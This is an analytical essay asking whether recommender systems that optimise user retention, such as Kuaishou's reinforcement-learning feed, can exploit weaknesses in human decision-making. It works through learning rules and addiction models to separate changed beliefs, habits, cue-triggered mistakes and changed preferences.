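# Can software that personalises rewards exploit weaknesses in human decision-making?

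## The question and the terms it needs

Kuaishou is a Chinese short-video app. Like TikTok and YouTube Shorts, it depends on a recommender system, which is software that picks the next few clips a person will see from a very large catalogue. Most recommenders predict how the person will respond to each clip and show the ones with the best predictions. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a version for Kuaishou with a longer-term aim. It learns which selections bring the user back to the app soonest.

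A session begins when the user opens the app. Eight models predict the user's response to each candidate clip (how long they will watch, whether they will like it, comment, follow the creator and so on). The recommender sets the weight of each prediction, and the app shows the six clips with the highest weighted scores. This repeats until the user leaves. When the user next opens the app, the system also receives the length of time they were away. The engineers trained the system by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error guided by a numerical score, to keep these absences as short as possible over many sessions. Watch time and interactions such as likes also count towards the training score. In the formal description, the recommender is the "agent" and the user is its "environment", as the board and the opponent are for a program learning Go.

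The engineers then split Kuaishou's users at random between this system and an older method of setting the weights. After about a hundred days, the first group was opening the app 0.45% more often and had 0.2% more daily active users. These percentages are small, but the app's audience is very large. *SWIM* (2026), a paper on a later change to the app's main feed, reports over 400 million users a day, who stay for more than two hours each on average. The engineers still judged that change by time spent in the app and by whether people returned over the following week. The aim is not limited to video apps. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month test on Pinterest, with about 12 million users in each group, of a recommender designed to bring people back to images they have saved. Clicks on saved images rose by roughly 1 to 1.4%.

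Cai and colleagues write that retention reflects user satisfaction. That must often be true, but retention doesn't distinguish someone who comes back at midnight because the clips are good from someone who had meant to be asleep by then. The question is whether repeated exposure to rewards chosen to increase retention can reinforce behaviour that goes against the user's interests, and whether it can in the long run change what the user wants.

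### The framework of 2018

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018) address a general form of this question in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*. They define an intelligent software agent (ISA) as any program that models its environment, uses the model to take actions that further its goals, and gathers information to update the model. They consider only ISAs whose environment includes a human user and whose reward depends on what that user does. The user's action might be a click, a purchase, a move in a game or a morning run, so these programs include news aggregators, online shops, video games and fitness trackers.

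The ISA and the user interact in a repeating cycle. First the ISA makes an offer, such as a video, an exercise or a set of products with prices. The offer may also include the order, layout and timing of these items. Then the user chooses, which reveals something about what they know and prefer, and also determines how well the offer worked for the ISA. Both sides learn from the result before the next offer.

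Burr and colleagues distinguish several ways an intelligent software agent (ISA) can influence a user's choice within a single interaction. Coercion takes options away, as when a viewer cannot skip an advertisement. Deception gives the user false expectations, and clickbait is a common example. In trading, the ISA offers something that benefits both sides. Nudging uses the user's mental shortcuts and biases without misdescribing the options or changing their rewards.

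They use the term "second-order effects" for effects that take longer. Users learn too, so a long run of interactions may lastingly change their beliefs or their utility function, the numerical ranking of outcomes that represents what a person prefers. A reader whose feed narrows to one kind of political article may mistake the selection for the general consensus. Repeated exposure to rewarding content might produce a behavioural addiction and change what the user prefers. A program that is rewarded for the next click could cause these changes as a side effect, without anyone intending them.

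The idea of a failure mode, from a 2013 book by the University of Minnesota neuroscientist A. David Redish, offers one explanation of why a working mind might be open to such exploitation. A failure mode is a way in which a decision system that normally works well produces bad choices when it meets particular inputs. For example, μ-opioid receptors help people recognise things of value and take pleasure in them. Heroin stimulates these receptors directly, so people feel euphoria even though they have found nothing of value. In *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, Redish (2021) says that the input need not be a drug, and he gives problem gambling as an example.

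Heroin is the clearest example of something that exploits a weakness in decision-making, but it may be slightly misleading because it acts chemically on receptors in the brain. A video clip is seen and heard like any other experience, so a personalised feed has to find a weakness that ordinary sights and sounds can trigger. *A unified framework for addiction* (Redish, Jensen and Johnson, 2008) lists ten vulnerabilities in human and animal decision-making, including overvaluing an outcome when planning, overvaluing an action out of habit, misclassifying one's situation, and discounting the future too fast. Each can lead a person back to the same addictive choice.

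On whether ISAs do in fact exploit such weaknesses, Burr and colleagues judged in 2018 that the evidence was insufficient to settle the matter. Most studies covered only a narrow part of it. One had reported addiction-like use of Facebook, but among college students and with an adapted version of the criteria for substance dependence, and several reviews had found too little support for a firm conclusion about social media. Their abstract is bolder: there they argue that the technology "can sometimes exploit and reinforce weaknesses in human beings". AIhub's *AI and human autonomy* (2020), a short summary of the work, has "could" in place of "can", which fits the evidence of the time better. (Experimenters have since tested the matter directly in the laboratory, with software in control of the rewards.)

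There is also a problem with terminology that more data would not have solved. Burr and colleagues explain in a footnote that they treat "utility", "reward" and "value" as interchangeable for simplicity, while noting that some disciplines define them differently. This does no harm when sorting nudges from trades, but it does when considering second-order effects. In a later note, they suggest that repeated exposure to selected rewards may alter the user's reward systems, "and thus their utility function". That inference holds only if a reward system and a utility function are the same thing, and whether changing one changes the other is a large part of what needs to be found out.

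### Utility, reward and learned value

The standard account of a choice, which Burr and colleagues also use, goes by expected utility. An agent in situation sᵢ considers an action a and computes

EU(a, sᵢ) = Σⱼ P(sⱼ | a, sᵢ) · U(a, sⱼ)

Here each sⱼ is a situation that might result, P is the probability the agent gives to that result, and U is how much the agent prefers it. The agent multiplies P by U for every possible result, adds up the products, does the same for the other available actions, and takes the action with the highest total. The formula is an idealisation, since real people have neither the time nor the information to do this in full. It is useful here because it separates beliefs (P) from preferences (U). A person can start choosing differently because either has changed, and an observer cannot tell which from the choice alone.

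A good deal of behaviour never goes through this sum at all. People, other animals and many programs also keep a running estimate of how well an action has paid so far, and correct it a little each time. The simplest rule for doing so is

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Q is the estimate, r is the reward just received, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The term in brackets is the reward prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward the learner expected.

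Suppose a new user has not yet learned to value opening the app, so Q = 0, and α is 0.2. On the first visit the user sees a very funny clip, so r = 10. The error is 10, and Q rises to 0.2 × 10 = 2. The second visit is also worth 10, but the user now expects 2, so the error is 10 − 2 = 8 and Q rises by 1.6 to 3.6. On the third visit the user finds nothing interesting, so r = 0. The error is −3.6, and Q falls by 0.72 to 2.88.

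Redish explains the same thing with a soda machine. If it gives two sodas for the price of one, the buyer becomes more willing to put money in. If it gives none, less willing. If it gives exactly the one soda that the buyer expected, the error is zero and there is nothing to learn, though the soda tastes as good as ever. (The full version of the rule in his chapter also counts the value of the situation that the action leads to, with a discount for delay. The correction by prediction error is the same.)

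r is an event, Q is a record of past events attached to an action, and U is what the person prefers. Q for opening the app can be high even in someone whose U ranks an evening of watching clips below almost anything else they might do. Computational models of addiction differ mainly in which of these quantities goes wrong, and how.

### Feedback between user and system

The learning rule describes the software about as well as it describes the user. The user learns how rewarding it is to open the app, while the recommender learns how many return visits it gets from showing a certain kind of clip. Each side's learning changes the other side's rewards. A user who finds a pleasing kind of clip comes back and picks more of them. This teaches the recommender to supply them, and the better supply gives the user more reason to come back. Burr and colleagues call this a positive feedback loop, in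 which a change in one part of a system increases another part, which in turn intensifies the original change. Their example of negative feedback is a search engine that answers a question well, so the user no longer needs it and leaves.

They worry that such loops could escalate into compulsive use, but the learning rule alone does not imply this. If every visit yields a reward of exactly 10, Q climbs towards 10, the prediction errors shrink towards zero, and learning stops. For use to keep increasing, something else must keep increasing, such as the match between the clips and the user's tastes, and that has a limit too. Positive feedback is a reason to expect some amplification, but how much is an empirical question.

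Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, found such a loop in a randomised field experiment. To reduce late-night use, a large short-video platform raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. It did this between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. The increase lasted for weeks after the platform removed the boost.

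Luo and colleagues suggest that, before the campaign, the recommender's estimates of some users' taste for celebrity content were too low. It therefore seldom showed them any, and so collected little data that could correct the estimates. During the campaign, users responded to the celebrities (if not to the advice), and the recommender used those responses as data and kept showing more related content afterwards. Luo and colleagues say their results are consistent with this mechanism, which is a weaker claim than having isolated it. If they are right, the users' tastes need not have changed, because the campaign could have given the recommender data about a taste they already had.

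### One extra hour, three explanations

In this invented example, a user can watch clips for an hour at ten in the evening or go to sleep. An hour of good clips is worth 6 to her, an hour of dull clips 1, and the hour of sleep 4. In January she thinks good and dull clips are equally likely, so watching has an expected utility of 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5. That is less than 4, so she goes to sleep. By June she watches for the extra hour every night. At least three different histories would produce the same usage log.

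| | Probability she gives to a good hour | Utility of a good hour | Expected utility of watching | Utility of sleep | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.5 | 6 | 3.5 | 4 | Sleeps |
| June, changed belief | 0.8 | 6 | 5.0 | 4 | Watches |
| June, habit | 0.5 | 6 | 3.5 | 4 | Watches anyway |
| June, changed utility | 0.5 | 8 | 4.5 | 4 | Watches |

If her belief has changed, she wants the same things she wanted in January but expects more from the app. The recommender may have got better at finding clips she enjoys, in which case she is right and the extra hour is a gain. Or she may be overestimating the app because she remembers a few unusually good evenings.

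In the habit case, her beliefs and preferences have not changed. She would go to sleep if she weighed her options, but she does not weigh them. Months of rewarded visits have given the action a high Q, so seeing the phone on the bedside table is enough to trigger it.

Her utility function has changed only in the last case. She now values a good hour of clips more than she did before, and she would say so even if she knew the true odds.

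Two interventions can distinguish these cases. In the first, the odds of a good hour are still even, and a friend convinces her of this. She goes back to sleeping if a wrong belief was the cause, but keeps watching if the cause was her utility or habit. In the second, the app shows only dull clips, and she knows it. Watching is then worth 1 whatever her earlier belief or utility, so she stops unless the cause is habit, in which case she keeps opening the app for some time. Researchers have long used the second intervention on animals. In the version Redish describes, a rat learns to press a lever for cheese, and the experimenters then pair cheese with a substance that makes the rat sick. Rats with a little training stop pressing, while rats with extended training continue even though they no longer want the cheese.

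Redish draws the same distinctions among drug users. A teenager who takes up smoking because he thinks it will make him look cool has made a mistake about the world. An addict who robs a shop to pay for drugs is planning, not acting out a well-practised habit. Redish concludes that a long record of drug use does not show which failure mode is affecting a given person, and that finding out takes specially designed tests. A long record of app use does not show this either. A real user may have all three changes at once.

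### Five claims

"Software exploits human weakness" therefore combines several claims that need different evidence. The *steering claim* is that software that controls rewards can shift people's choices while it runs. This is the easiest claim to support, and the Kuaishou experiment does so by showing that one way of choosing clips brought people back more often than another. Both groups had a feed that software had tuned, so the 0.45% is the difference between two such feeds. The effect of having the feed at all could be much larger. The steering claim is not very alarming on its own, because a supermarket discount also steers people.

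The *personalisation claim* is that adapting rewards to the individual shifts choices more than the best schedule that ignores the individual. A schedule is the rule that sets when, and after which action, a reward comes. Slot machines offer everybody the same odds, and some people play them for hours, so a strong effect on behaviour doesn't prove that software needed to know anything about the person. Testing the claim therefore requires a comparison with the best impersonal schedule. Burr and colleagues cite studies covering 3.5 million people in which advertisements matched to personality drew up to 40% more clicks, and up to 50% more purchases, than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. But an advertisement aimed at the wrong personality is a weak baseline, and studies of advertising messages tell us little about schedules of reward.

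The *persistence claim* is that the shift outlasts the rewards that produced it. The sleep-reminder experiment doesn't test this claim. The extra use continued after the campaign ended, but only the boost had stopped. The feed was still running and, according to Luo and colleagues, by then offered more of what those users liked. A test of persistence would have to remove the rewards and observe what people do without them.

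If the behaviour does survive, the *changed-utility claim* is still open. It holds that the person's wants have changed, and not only their beliefs or habits, but beliefs and habits can also outlive the rewards that formed them. Burr and colleagues also mention research suggesting that people often have no settled preference until they face a choice, and construct one then. If this is true of all preferences, there may be no stable utility function for an app to alter, and a different answer in June might reflect only a different way of asking. That seems unlikely, but a convincing demonstration would still have to find the same shift under several ways of asking.

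The last claim is the *exploitation claim*, that the shift leaves users worse off by their own considered standard. This can happen without a change in their utility function. The woman in the example gives up 4 for something worth 3.5 because she wrongly believes that the clips have improved, although her preferences are the same. A changed utility function also does not imply exploitation, since a person whom a fitness app has taught to love running may be grateful for it. Redish similarly distinguishes dysfunction from harm, with the examples of synaesthesia, a dysfunction that hurts nobody, and tribal war, which does enormous harm but probably involves no dysfunction.

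Burr and colleagues give two reasons to suspect that what people click on differs from what they prefer on reflection. Data from an app that tracks phone use showed that people spent an average of 59 minutes a day on Facebook and that 64% of users regretted it. In a 2012 experiment, researchers trained a program on which headlines readers clicked. The program's scores, learned from the BBC's own audience, ranked tabloids such as the Daily Mirror and the Sun above the BBC. Burr and colleagues suggest that the software may be learning what people cannot resist. That is a fair reading, though the regret was self-reported and the BBC's readers did keep going to the BBC.

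The hardest case is a change in the utility function itself, because this also changes the standard for judging whether the user is better off. The woman whose utility function changed gains half a unit from every extra hour by her June preferences (4.5 against 4), but loses half a unit by her January preferences (3.5 against 4). We cannot use usage data to choose between the two standards, so anyone who wants to call the change exploitation has to say which one counts, preferably before looking at the results.

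## How rewards could change what a person wants

Most theories of how a repeated reward might change what a person wants come from research on drugs. They disagree about which part of a decision goes wrong, and some depend on a chemical effect that a video clip may not be able to produce. A theory applies to a feed only if personalised digital rewards can start the process it describes.

### A prediction error that learning cannot cancel

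Under the learning rule Q ← Q + α(r − Q), a constant reward stops having any effect once Q has caught up with it. In 2004 Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, worked out what would follow if a drug kept Q from ever catching up. Dopamine cells in the midbrain fire in a burst when an animal receives an unexpected reward. Once a cue reliably predicts the reward, they respond to the cue instead, which suggests that dopamine carries the reward prediction error. But cocaine raises dopamine directly, however well the animal expected it. Redish therefore gave the error, δ, a floor:

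δ = max{ γᵈ[R(Sₗ) + V(Sₗ)] − V(Sₖ) + D(Sₗ), D(Sₗ) }

Here the animal leaves situation Sₖ and enters Sₗ after a delay d. R is the reward there, V is the learned value of a situation, and γ (between 0 and 1) discounts whatever takes longer to arrive. D is the drug's dopamine surge. For natural rewards, Redish keeps the ordinary error, which has no minimum and so can be negative.

For a single action with an immediate reward, the formula simplifies to δ = max(r − Q + D, D). Suppose α is 0.1 and the reward is 1. Without a drug, Q rises from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.19, and after 50 trials it stays within 0.01 of 1. With a drug that sets D to 0.1, Q passes 1 on the 23rd trial and keeps rising, because every further dose adds at least 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. After 1,000 trials Q is about 10.8, although the reward is still 1.

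In Redish's simulations, which used a smaller surge of 0.025, the more often the agent had taken the drug, the more likely it was to choose it again. It could still choose an alternative reward if that reward was large enough. Raising the cost also reduced drug-taking, but only about half as steeply as it reduced the pursuit of natural rewards. Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that real values grow without limit. He also ran a version in which dopamine lost 1% of its effect with every dose, and the agent behaved much the same even though all values stayed finite.

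Experimental results are mixed. One prediction concerned blocking, in which an animal that already knows a tone predicts food learns nothing about a light that comes on with the tone, because the food is no longer a surprise. If a drug always produces a positive prediction error, an animal given the drug instead of food should learn about the light too. Redish reports in his later chapter that the first test, in 2007, contradicted this prediction, because rats showed blocking with a drug as well. A 2014 test with nicotine also found blocking in most rats, but not in those that responded most strongly to the drug, even though they showed normal blocking with food.

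Another experiment counts against the model more directly. Rats learned that two levers gave equal doses of cocaine, then the experimenters removed one lever and reduced the dose on the other. Under the model, the remaining lever should still have gained value, but the results did not fit this. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* (2013) adds that models of this kind wrongly imply that immediate punishment is ineffective from the start, whereas animals become insensitive to it only after prolonged use. Even so, *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* (2025) calls the idea a leading hypothesis of why drug cues trigger craving. The model probably describes a vulnerable minority better than it describes users in general.

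### Whether expectations catch up

In *Disordered gambling*, a review of gambling as a behavioural addiction, Clark (2014) points out that the 2004 model implies natural behaviours cannot cause addiction, because no drug stimulates dopamine from outside. Yet gambling does cause addiction. Likes and videos also involve no drug to keep the prediction error above zero, so a user who expects a good clip and gets one should have a prediction error of zero, and Q should level off.

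That objection seems right about this mechanism. A feed could reproduce the drug's floor only if its rewards kept improving. Suppose the first visit is worth 1 and each later visit is worth 0.01 more than the last. The user's expectations then lag behind the rewards, and with α = 0.1 the error settles at 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.1, the same as the drug's floor.

| Visits or doses | Q, constant reward of 1 | Q, drug with a floor of 0.1 | Q, feed that improves by 0.01 a visit |
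|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.27 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.77 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 10.77 | 10.90 |

The last two columns are nearly the same, but after 1,000 doses the drug user's Q is 10.8 for a reward of 1, while the feed user's Q is 10.9 for a reward of about 11. The feed has actually become eleven times as good. No recommender is likely to keep improving a feed like that, and when the improvement stops, Q catches up with the reward within a few dozen visits.

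People's expectations may not fully catch up even with a constant reward. In *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*, LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues (2025) asked 455 people to inspect phones from an imaginary factory and, after each one, estimate the chance that the next would work. An algorithm that searches for simple equations found that their estimate, Q, changed by about 0.11r − 0.24Q² per trial, where r is 1 for a working phone and 0 for a defective one. By that equation, someone who saw only working phones would settle at √(0.11/0.24), or about 0.68, rather than 1. So a prediction error can persist indefinitely without raising Q further. The equation explained only about a fifth of the variation in people's answers, though, and it describes what they expected rather than what they wanted.

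A person could also come to prefer an app because other rewards lost value, even if the app's own value did not rise. *Relative expected value of drugs versus competing rewards*, a 2020 review, sets out the view that addiction depends on how a drug's value compares with that of other rewards. Dezfouli and colleagues (2009) added a related idea to Redish's model. In their version, long exposure to cocaine raises the threshold that any reward has to exceed. For a feed to have this effect, months of watching clips would have to dull the pleasure of other things. Other rewards could also decline for a more ordinary reason, without any change in the brain, if friends stop calling someone who never goes out with them.

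Drugs and natural rewards may differ less in appeal than in their effects on dopamine. Clark reports that food raised dopamine by 37% in one reward area of the rat brain, while injected stimulants raised it at least fivefold. Yet most rats choose sugar over cocaine when offered both, and only about 10% reliably choose cocaine. A digital reward might not need to match a drug's effect on dopamine to compete with a person's other evening activities.

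### The ten vulnerabilities

Redish, Jensen and Johnson's 2008 list of vulnerabilities is much broader than the dopamine model. The table gives all ten, with what a digital reward would have to do to exploit each one. The right-hand column is an extrapolation from a general theory of addiction, and no experiment supports it.

| Vulnerability | What a digital reward would have to do |
|---|---|
| Moving away from homeostasis (the body's balance) | Create a bodily need that more use relieves, or seems to |
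| Changed set points | Make the user need the app in order to feel normal |
| Euphoric, reward-like signals | Give pleasure out of proportion to anything of value |
| Overvaluation in planning | Make the user expect more enjoyment than comes |
| Faulty search of actions and outcomes | Bring the app to mind before better alternatives |
| Misclassified situations | Make chance look like skill, or a dull feed look like bad luck |
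| Overvaluation by habit | Keep the learned value of opening the app above what it delivers |
| Imbalance between planning and habit | Catch the user when habit is in charge, such as when tired |
| Over-fast discounting | Pay out now and leave the cost for later |
| Changed learning rates | Make good sessions teach the user more than bad ones |

Discounting delayed rewards too quickly is probably the easiest weakness for an app to exploit, since the clips come at once and the tiredness comes in the morning. As Redish explains, people and other animals discount delayed rewards along a curve close to V = R/(1 + kd), where R is the reward, d is the delay and k measures impatience. With this curve, a person's preferences can reverse just because the rewards are closer. Suppose that an hour of clips at 10 p.m. is worth 3, feeling rested at 8 the next morning is worth 5, and k is 0.1 per hour.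 At 8 a.m. on the first day, the clips are 14 hours away and the rest is 24 hours away, so their values are 3/2.4 = 1.25 and 5/3.4 = 1.47, and the person plans to sleep. At 10 p.m. the values are 3 and 5/2 = 2.5, so the person watches the clips instead.

A small simulation suggests that immediate rewards can mislead even a learner without a dopamine system. In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) trained programs to play Snake, a game in which eating lengthens the snake and makes it harder to steer. They added a "drug" that gave a larger reward than an ordinary seed but lengthened the snake by four or eight squares instead of one. Programs trained with the drug ended with lower scores than programs for which the drug carried no reward. They also ate slightly more of the drug than of the seeds, but this difference was not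 significant, and the programs may simply have needed to explore more. The study weakly supports the general point that predicting the next reward accurately does not guarantee a good decision.

### Unpredictable rewards and extinction

Slot machines pay on a variable-ratio schedule, so the number of plays between wins varies unpredictably around an average. A feed is similar when good clips turn up among dull ones. This schedule keeps prediction errors from disappearing. If one clip in ten is worth 10 and the rest are worth nothing, Q hovers around 1, so a good clip produces an error of about +9 and a dull one an error of about −1. The errors cancel on average because good clips are nine times rarer. Unpredictability therefore keeps the user learning, but under the basic rule it doesn't make Q grow indefinitely.

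However, it may make Q too high. LaFollette and colleagues' equation implies that people overestimate unlikely rewards, as well as underestimating likely ones. For a reward that comes one time in ten, it gives an average expectation of about 0.2, twice the true value. If this holds for clips as it does for imaginary phones, a feed with rare good moments would seem better than it is. The overestimate has a limit, and it is an error of belief.

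Unpredictable rewards do seem to strengthen persistence. When rewards stop, the behaviour they trained fades, which is called extinction. Psychologists have known since the 1930s that behaviour usually fades more slowly if it was rewarded occasionally than if it was rewarded every time. The basic learning rule does not easily explain this, because occasional rewards produce a lower Q, which should fall below any given level sooner. A likely explanation is that the learner cannot tell that the rewards have stopped. If every earlier trial was rewarded, a single failure is evidence of a change. But if rewards came one time in ten, twenty failures in a row would still happen about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

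Redish conceded in 2004 that his model also handled extinction poorly, and in 2007 he and colleagues proposed a model that treats losses differently. A win raises the value of an action, but a loss may lead the learner to decide that it was in a different kind of situation. A gambler can then blame a loss on the wrong table or a bad day and go on believing in the game. Clark says this helps explain why losses do not erase what wins have taught. The model also gives a large role to an early big win. In one group of people with gambling disorder, 26% said they had won big the first time they gambled, with an average win of $620. The figure is suggestive, but it relies on memories from years later, and people with a gambling problem may be more likely to remember such a win.

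Clark extends the same model to video games, which often deliver rewards unpredictably, run several reward schedules at once (killing a monster, finishing a level, finding a hidden room), and get harder as the player improves, so that success never becomes certain. Near misses (losses that look close to wins) may also matter, since people play gambling machines for longer when the machines deliver a moderate number of them.

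Software that personalises rewards could exploit these weaknesses by showing new users the best clips in their first sessions, and another good one when they seem about to leave. A fixed schedule cannot do the second, but experiments would be needed to show how much it adds.

### Habit and the devaluation test

The standard demonstration of habit is the devaluation test, in which well-trained rats kept pressing a lever for cheese they no longer wanted. Damage to particular brain areas can shift an animal between planning and habit, which suggests that the two are partly separate systems. Several drugs, including cocaine and alcohol, seem to push animals towards habit. Redish describes a model in which a drug does this by disrupting the planning system and speeding up learning in the habit system.

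The human evidence is weaker. Shimomura, Kato and Morita (2021), in *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, write that human studies have not convincingly supported the idea that habit dominates in people who cannot stop drinking, smoking or gambling. The researchers propose a mechanism between habit and planning, called a successor representation. It stores which situations usually follow from the present one, so a person can anticipate them without thinking through every step. This is more flexible than pure habit, but it can go wrong if the stored pattern is out of date, as it might be for someone who has ended their evenings on the phone for years and has just decided to stop.

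For a digital reward to form a habit, the user would need a stable cue, many repetitions and little reason to reconsider. A phone on the bedside table is a stable cue. Personalised rewards could increase repetition by bringing the user back more often, but any sufficiently good reward would do the same. Because a habit requires neither a chemical surge nor a false belief, it is one of the more plausible ways for an app to change what a person wants. Field experiments have since estimated how much past digital use increases later use through habit, and they are better evidence than the experiments on rats.

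How hard an animal works for a reward does not reliably show how much the animal values it. In a progressive-ratio test, each reward requires more lever presses than the last, and rats will press more for cocaine than for water sweetened with saccharin. But when rats can choose between the two, they mostly choose the sweet water. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* (2010) attributes much of this discrepancy to cocaine's stimulant effect, which makes rats work harder at whatever they are doing. When the experimenters made the rats wait ten minutes after each dose, they pressed for cocaine only about as much as for sweet water. The delay did not affect how much they pressed for sweet water.

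Long sessions on an app could mislead in a similar way. One clip leads straight into the next, so a two-hour session may partly reflect how little effort it takes to continue. An enforced pause between clips would be roughly equivalent to the ten-minute wait. If use then dropped sharply, session length had overstated how much the user valued the clips.

### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, concluded that dopamine drives "wanting", the pull towards a reward, separately from "liking", the pleasure in it. They altered rats' brain chemistry and watched the animals' faces for expressions of pleasure and disgust. Changing dopamine affected how strongly rewards reinforced behaviour but not the expressions of pleasure, which did change when opioid signals were altered. Redish mentions an older finding consistent with this, that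 the electrical brain stimulation patients repeated most readily was not always the kind they found most pleasant.

In this theory, repeated drug use makes the wanting system oversensitive, especially to cues. *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation* (2013) tested part of this in rats by pairing a cue with a reward under conditions that normally have little effect on behaviour. Rats previously exposed to cocaine pressed a lever more when the cue came on, while unexposed rats did not. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.05). *Temporal Dynamics of Reward Dysfunction in Psychiatric Disorders*, a 2026 review, concludes that drug cues can trigger craving even in people who expect little pleasure from the drug.

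For software to have the same effect, repeated rewards would have to sensitise people to notifications or app icons without a drug. Research on gambling gives some reason to think this is possible. In an experiment that Clark describes, people with gambling disorder chose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later, with pictures of casinos and slot machines in the background. They chose the smaller sum more often when the picture made them crave gambling. But these people already had the disorder, so the experiment doesn't show whether gambling had sensitised them or whether people who react strongly to cues are more likely to become gamblers. Brain measurements of app users have the same limitation.

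Stronger wanting amounts to a changed utility function only if it changes how the person ranks their options on reflection. Someone may feel a strong pull to open an app and still rank it below sleep whenever they think about it. Holton and Berridge (2014) write that an addict's desire "takes on a life of its own", but they reject the idea that the addict has no control over it. People cannot switch off their dopamine system, but they may be able to limit how it affects what they do. On this view, a person may crave something without having changed their judgement about it.

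### Rational addiction

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, economists at the University of Chicago, took a very different approach in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). Their consumer makes no mistakes. What a person gets from consuming something today depends on a stock of past consumption, which grows with use and decays over time:

Kₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)Kₜ + cₜ

K is the stock, c is this period's consumption, and λ is the share of the stock that fades each period. For a harmful addiction, a larger stock makes the consumer worse off overall but makes another unit of consumption more attractive. The consumer knows all this and chooses the plan with the highest total utility, giving less weight to later periods.

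In this example, the woman deciding between late-night clips and sleep does one or the other each month. Sleep is worth 4 and watching is worth 3.5 + 0.4K, where K is her stock of past watching. Tiredness from past watching takes away 0.3K either way, and half the stock fades each month. If she has never watched, she sleeps and gets 4. If she has watched for a long time, K is 2, and another month of watching gives her 3.5 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 3.7, while a month of sleep would give her only 4 − 0.6 = 3.4.

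She is worse off than if she had never started, but watching is still the better choice for this month. If she quits, her next months are worth 3.4, 3.7, 3.85 and so on towards 4, compared with 3.7 every month if she keeps watching. Quitting is the better plan unless she values next month at less than two-thirds of this one, in which case it is rational to continue. She would not have started in an ordinary month, but a lonely winter or an unusually good run of clips could have raised K above 1.25, the point at which watching becomes better than sleep within the month.

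This example requires extreme impatience, which is a common complaint about the theory. Another is that real people discount along the curve that produces preference reversals, while Becker and Murphy's consumer never reverses. Redish proposes a way to test rational addiction against his own model. He argues that rational addiction predicts that addicts respond to cost about as much as other consumers do, while his model predicts that they respond less and less as they keep using the drug.

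The idea of a stock fits a personalised app well because much of K could be outside the user. The more someone watches, the more data the recommender has, and the better the next hour is likely to be. Accounts the user follows and game characters built up over months work in the same way. For the idea to apply, past use would have to raise the value of further use more than it raises the value of everything else. Researchers could test part of this by giving some users a new account with no history. If those users then lost interest, much of the stock had been in the software, and their tastes need not have changed.

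### Cue-triggered mistakes

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, then both economists at Stanford, also modelled addicts as having stable preferences and being able to plan, but allowed them to make mistakes. In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004), a person is normally in a "cold" mode and chooses what they prefer. A cue can switch them into a "hot" mode, in which they consume the drug whether or not they prefer to. Past use makes the switch more likely. The person understands this and can plan around it, such as by avoiding places where cues are common.

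Suppose watching is worth 3.5 to our user and sleep 4, and that she has a 30% chance of entering the hot mode if her phone is by the bed. She loses 0.5 whenever this happens, or 0.15 a night on average. If leaving the phone in the kitchen reduces the chance to 5%, her average loss falls to 0.025, so she should accept up to 0.125 of inconvenience a night to keep it there. A person who watches because she prefers to would not accept any inconvenience to make watching less likely.

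*Addiction: Choice or Compulsion?* (2013) describes something similar in psychological terms, as an entrenched response to cues that repeatedly leads a person away from the choice they judge best. It adds that some people may feel no conflict, perhaps because they rationalise what they do, and so would not think of moving the phone.

Software could trigger this mechanism more easily than any of the others, because it would only have to learn which notifications, at which hours, tend to be followed by a visit. The content could stay the same, and the user would not have to enjoy it more. Personalisation has an obvious advantage here, because a cue that works at midnight for one person may do nothing for another. The mechanism would apply only if a notification can produce something like the hot mode, but Bernheim and Rangel based their argument on drugs.

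### Telling a changed utility function from a mistake

People consume more because it is the better choice for them in only one of these models, and even in that model their utility function is fixed.

| Model | What use changes | Does the utility function change? | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncancellable prediction error | Learned value of the action | No | Choices respond less to cost as use continues |
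| Misjudged unpredictable rewards | Beliefs about the odds | No | Accurate information reduces use |
| Habit | Strength of the response to a cue | No | Use continues after the outcome loses its appeal |
| Wanting without liking | Pull of the cue | Not necessarily | Craving grows while enjoyment does not |
| Rational addiction | Stock of past use | The current ranking does, the full function does not | Use falls as soon as people learn of a future price rise |
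| Cue-triggered mistakes | Chance of entering the hot mode | No | People pay to avoid the cues |

In the rational-addiction row, whether the woman's preferences changed depends on what one calls the utility function. Becker and Murphy would say they didn't, because she ranks every combination of watching, sleep and stock as she did before. But if she had to choose between sleep and clips tonight, she would now choose clips, where she once would have chosen sleep. A shifted set point, as in the second of the ten vulnerabilities, is ambiguous in the same way. For the changed-utility claim, it seems more useful to look at what she would choose tonight, since people who worry about apps are worried about what users come to want in practice. It still matters whether the new ranking disappears when the stock does.

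The most informative observation would be a binding choice about the future, made by an informed user away from any cues. For example, on a Sunday morning a user learns how much they enjoyed last month's late-night sessions, then decides whether the app should lock at ten every night next month. They should want the lock if their use is a habit or a cue-triggered mistake, and want it more as use grows, but they should refuse it if they have come to prefer watching. Users who discount the future too quickly should also take the lock, so the choice distinguishes mistakes from preferences better than it distinguishes between kinds of mistake. A refusal is harder to interpret, because users who underestimate their own susceptibility would also refuse. Comparing their forecasts of next month's use with their actual use would identify many of them.

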